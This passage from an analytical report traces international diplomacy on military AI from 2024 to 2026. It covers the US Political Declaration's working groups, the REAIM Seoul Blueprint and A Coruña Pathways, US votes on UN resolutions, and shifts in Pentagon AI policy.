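This list overlaps only partly with the list for the Call to Action. China endorsed the Call but not the Declaration. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. Austria, New Zealand and Israel endorsed only the Declaration. Austria and New Zealand also wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, so they evidently did not think endorsing the Declaration would prevent one.

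Stewart took the same view in her interview. She said that the Declaration was consistent with Austria's UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States had supported, and that there could eventually be a place for a binding agreement. She objected that the technology changes quickly and that governments do not yet share a definition of AI. Her position was softer than the one the United States had taken in Geneva, but it did not commit the United States to anything. The November text also contains a promise to work on the measures "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere.

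### The plenary and the working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State Department organised it with the Pentagon, and CISSM, a research centre at the university, co-hosted. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. They came from 46 endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 observer states, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The other eight endorsing states therefore sent nobody. One country endorsed the Declaration during the meeting.

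Unlike the REAIM summits, the plenary was for governments and took place mostly in private. Stewart said this let officials discuss the problems they faced and how to put the measures into practice. The two departments split the keynotes, with Stewart speaking on the first day and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, on the second.

Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon. Matthew Kuan Johnson of the CDAO showed delegates its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide released in November 2023 to help staff apply the department's principles. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described their own policies. Mortelmans said that the United States was not trying to impose its standards and could learn from others, especially Ukraine, which had used AI and autonomy in war. Participants repeatedly raised the problem of unintended bias, noting that biased data could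 lead a military system to mistake civilians for combatants.

The delegates set up three working groups, which together cover nine of the ten measures. No group covers Measure A, the general duty to adopt and implement the principles.

- **Assurance**, led by the United States and Bahrain, deals with well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure (measures H, I and J).
- **Accountability**, led by Canada and Portugal, deals with appropriate care, auditable documentation and training (measures E, F and G).
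- **Oversight**, led by Austria, deals with legal reviews, senior officials and unintended bias (measures B, C and D).

Mortelmans said that the United States chose the technical group because it had a "comparative advantage" there. As an example of the problems that group would consider, Stewart said that a military might design an AI system for one purpose and then, during an operation, use it somewhere quite different without adapting it. The system could fail even if it had passed every test for its original purpose.

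The groups were to report to a second plenary in 2025, and the United States wanted other endorsing states to host further meetings every year. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* later referred to the Declaration's capacity-building work as "previously done", which suggests that the work had lapsed.

### What endorsers promised to publish

Each endorsing state promises to make its commitment public and to "release appropriate information" about how it implements the measures. The Declaration sets no deadline or format, and each government decides what is appropriate. The February version was firmer on one point, because it called on states to publish their principles for military AI. Measure A now requires them only to adopt and implement the Declaration's principles.

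There is little public evidence that endorsers have kept the second half of the promise, to release information about how they are implementing the Declaration. Japan's foreign ministry posted the text online, which publicises the commitment but gives no information about implementation. The South Korean, Ukrainian and Dutch briefings at the plenary came closer, but their audience was other governments. The United States has published the most, including Directive 3000.09, its five principles and the toolkit. However, the directive and the principles are older than the Declaration, and all three documents set out what the Pentagon's staff should do, not how far they have done it. In January 2024 Kahn called for a way to measure countries' progress on the principles, which the Declaration does not provide.

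## Seoul in 2024 and the US refusal in A Coruña in 2026

The second summit took place at a hotel in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised it, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The hosts again did not invite Russia.

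*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) lists three plenary panels, 47 smaller sessions and an exhibition in the hotel lobby, where South Korean companies promoted their military AI. Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, found it ironic that delegates treated it as inevitable that rules would take years, while outside the doors "companies are actively selling the very systems" in question (*From Principles to Action*, Carnegie Council, 2024).

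At the close, 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action, including the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. Lee reported for Reuters, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, that about 30 governments sent a representative but did not endorse it. They included China, India and Israel.

### What the Blueprint added

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 clauses on international security, implementation and future governance. Like the Call to Action, it is not binding, but it does use the word "weapon". Clause 4 lists five uses of AI that deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. This partly answers the complaint that the Call treated logistics software the same as autonomous weapons.

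Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the first summit had been about shared understanding and that governments were now moving towards action. He said the new text laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make. Clause 3 lists possible dangers, including design flaws, biased data, misuse, arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, but no clause describes what an assessment should cover, who should carry it out or when. The endorsing states commit only to "engaging in further discussions" on testing, monitoring and national oversight.

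The provisions on people are firmer. Humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and they can never transfer that responsibility to machines. Clause 9 also calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures that relate to "human judgement and control over the use of force". The Pentagon's term is "judgement", and US delegates had resisted "control" in Geneva, so the United States made a concession by endorsing the Blueprint. The concession was small because each government decides what involvement is appropriate.

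In Clause 5 of the Blueprint, states stress the need to prevent AI from helping governments or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. They also call it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had put almost word for word the same commitment in its own Declaration in February 2023 but dropped it by November. The Blueprint adds that the commitment is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which may have made it easier for states that want disarmament to accept.

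The United States, France and the United Kingdom had already made this commitment in a 2022 statement, which Pakistan, also nuclear-armed, had not joined. The other five nuclear-armed states did not endorse the Blueprint. Some news coverage overstated the clause. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) referred to a ban in its headline, but the Blueprint prohibits nothing, and the nuclear commitment takes up half of one of its 20 clauses.

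RSIS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, considered the nuclear clause one of the three points most likely to help develop norms, along with legal reviews and data governance. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who wrote the Carnegie Council article, called the principles the "lowest common denominator" and found it telling that some 30 governments had still not accepted them. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, thought the principles had to be modest because many countries would refuse to take part if the process went too fast. Both could be right about Seoul, where the text was weak and a third of the governments present still did not accept it.

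### The American part in Seoul

Radha Plumb, who ran the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, spoke in a plenary session on 9 September, according to a photo caption in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The session was about responsible AI use, so it was probably the panel on putting principles into practice. Lee, AFP and Daum News did not quote Plumb in their reports on the summit. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024) named five speakers from the opening plenary, including a Lockheed Martin executive and the American analyst Paul Scharre, but not Plumb.

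Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology at the National Security Council, made the clearest American statement on the nuclear clause earlier that summer. He said it was long-standing US policy that autonomous systems should not get near a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that "all countries around the world should sign up to that". The clause in Seoul let countries do so in a document that the United States had not written.

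Paul Lyons, a former US Navy captain at a Washington think tank, used the phrase "responsible speed" again in Seoul. He told a panel that responsible speed was important but that there was also "an innovation race", and that whoever moved first would decide which values applied. Lyons was not speaking for the government, and he emphasized speed more than Jenkins had in The Hague.

South Korean officials said the Blueprint addressed many of the same issues as the US Declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. Clause 19 of the Blueprint acknowledges the Declaration by name, alongside REAIM's own Global Commission and the Geneva talks, and states that these efforts should complement each other. Rosen urged US diplomats to keep signing up countries to the Declaration, "particularly allies who may be among the worst abusers of this technology".

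### Why China did not endorse the Blueprint

China sent a delegation and took part in the ministers' roundtable but gave no public reason for staying out. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment. At the roundtable, its representatives pointed out that Beijing had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). That fits with its ambassador's remarks in The Hague about preferring the United Nations.

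Any other explanation for China's decision not to endorse the Seoul Blueprint is inference. The foundation suggested that American restrictions on advanced chips had made Beijing wary of any framework that could further slow its military AI. China may also have objected to the nuclear clause. The White House had disclosed before the summit that China refused to commit to keeping humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and the Call to Action, which China did endorse, had no such clause. The Blueprint's mention of the US Declaration may have discouraged China too.

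A lack of concern about military AI is a less likely explanation. Rosen reported that Chinese representatives in a smaller session privately expressed worry about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. But they could have said the same in public without endorsing anything, so their remarks are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

### American votes at the United Nations

At the Seoul summit, Kenya's defence minister announced that her country would join REAIM's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, in leading the first UN resolution on responsible military AI. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The United States voted for the resolution, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

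A year later the United States voted against the second Dutch and South Korean resolution, which scheduled three days of informal talks in Geneva for 2026. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations record. China neither opposed the text nor abstained.

The United States' *Explanation of vote* said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution risked starting a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces. That is a lot to read into three days of informal talks, but the fear of where they might lead had some basis. The Secretary-General had recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, and the talks were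 a first step towards it.

The United States also changed its vote on autonomous weapons, supporting Austria's resolution in 2024 but opposing the 2025 version, which passed by 164 votes to 6. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributed the shift partly to the change of administration, but also to geopolitical tension and objections to the wording. The 2025 text called for work on an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which earlier US administrations had also resisted in Geneva.

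Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported a third US vote against a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. This new resolution, on AI in nuclear command and control, passed the committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It went further than the nuclear commitment in Seoul because it demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, while the Blueprint covers only actions critical to a decision on use. A government could consistently accept the Blueprint's commitment and reject the resolution, so the vote was not necessarily a reversal of the US position in Seoul.

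### Pentagon policy since January 2025

In the same explanation of vote, the United States called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI, including by the military. As evidence it cited its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, and its five ethical principles for AI, and described each as the first of its kind. The administration evidently still found both documents useful in diplomacy, but citing them does not show how strictly the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, applies them.

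In the explanation, Washington welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN" but did not mention the Political Declaration, which would have been the obvious example. Bruun and colleagues note that the Secretary-General's report of June 2025 still listed the Declaration among current initiatives and included the view that such efforts outside the United Nations are useful but risk fragmenting the discussion.

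The Pentagon shifted its emphasis towards faster adoption of AI. Shinego's *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security* described how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's push for "innovation, lethality and readiness" was shaping the department's approach to AI. In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy and merged six innovation bodies within a few days. *미국 국방부 CDAO (인공지능최고책임자)*, a book about the CDAO by the South Korean lawyer 김 (2026), reports that the new documents treated data hoarding as a security threat. They gave the armed services 30 days to send the CDAO a list of all the data they held.

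The push for speed predated Hegseth. In December 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, Plumb announced an AI Rapid Capabilities Office at the Pentagon. By April 2025 she had left the CDAO and was warning that the United States might lose its technological lead to China if it did not develop and deploy AI faster (Defense One's *'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025)). The Biden administration had combined this urgency with diplomacy on responsible use, but its successor lost interest in the diplomacy while continuing to push for speed.

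### A Coruña, February 2026

The third summit, planned for September 2025, took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that more than 1,500 people registered and that more than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations attended (*Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI*, 2026). Waldersee reported for Reuters that only 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the Pathways to Action by the close, and that the United States and China were not among them (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

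A later list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, so ten governments endorsed the document after the summit. The total is still 16 fewer than in Seoul. The list includes France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and Pakistan. It also includes Norway and the Philippines, which had not endorsed the American Declaration.

Neither Waldersee nor the Spanish hosts reported an American explanation. Several delegates and other attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about future relations, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Their account concerns other governments' hesitation more than Washington's. The list of signatories offers some support for it. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against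 Russia, are all missing, although two months earlier all four had co-sponsored the UN resolution that the United States opposed. They may have had other reasons for not signing.

Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, explained it differently, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not. He thought Russia's and China's speed made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use.

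### Whether the text explains the refusal

Afina was right that the REAIM Pathways to Action are more concrete. They have 28 paragraphs, 21 of them recommendations, and they turn several of the Blueprint's general aims into things a defence ministry could do. But they also leave out some of the Blueprint's most sensitive material:

| Subject | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
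|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Human role | Appropriate involvement, with measures on judgement and control over the use of force | Decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it; the right degree of involvement depends on context |
| Risk assessment | Risks need assessing, but no procedure | States should consider assessments before deployment and update them regularly |
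| Testing | A commitment to further discussion | States should build testing into doctrine and procurement, and tie systems to the uses they have tested |
| Legal review | Encouragement to develop procedures | States should review AI-enabled weapons, in line with their existing obligations |
| US Political Declaration | Named among related initiatives | No mention |
| UN resolutions | Takes note of the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons | Notes the 2024 and 2025 resolutions on military AI |

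Most of the Pathways should have been easy for the United States to accept. The Pentagon's own rules already required testing, legal review, training and well-defined uses, in more detail than the Pathways. The Pathways recommend that defence ministries appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent", and the CDAO had a chief of responsible AI by 2022. They also drop the phrase "human control". In the 2025 Geneva talks, the US delegation argued that human judgment and control were useful guidance but not existing legal requirements, and nothing in the Pathways contradicts that.

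A few of the recommended measures would be new. States should keep audit trails and have ways to report incidents. To build confidence, they could share their approaches to legal review, consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, and explore visits to each other's facilities. A government determined to keep its military AI secret might dislike these measures, but they are voluntary, and the most intrusive have exceptions for national security.

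If the United States objected to the wording, the most likely reason is paragraph 3, which notes the UN resolution that it had voted against in December. But noting a resolution does not mean approving it, and the United States had endorsed the Blueprint, which referred to an earlier resolution in a similar way. By 2026, the American attitude to UN work on AI had changed. Even so, the American objection to UN control does not apply directly to REAIM, which is the kind of engagement outside the United Nations that the United States had said it welcomed.

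The refusal therefore probably stemmed more from the administration's general dislike of international commitments on AI than from any particular paragraph. A vote the following week fits this reading. On 12 February the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it (AP (2026)). The panel does not cover military uses, so the American objection extended beyond rules for the armed forces.

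### The rest of 2026

The informal talks that the United States had voted against took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. The United States did not attend, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Experts there discussed the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli airstrikes of February to April. Many participants warned that such software speeds up targeting decisions and leaves less time for human judgment.

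The options ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The participants agreed on little except that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador asked states to think about next steps for the General Assembly that autumn. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, treated the discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI, alongside the existing forums.

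The United States did take part in the November review conference on autonomous weapons and helped weaken its outcome. Nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).
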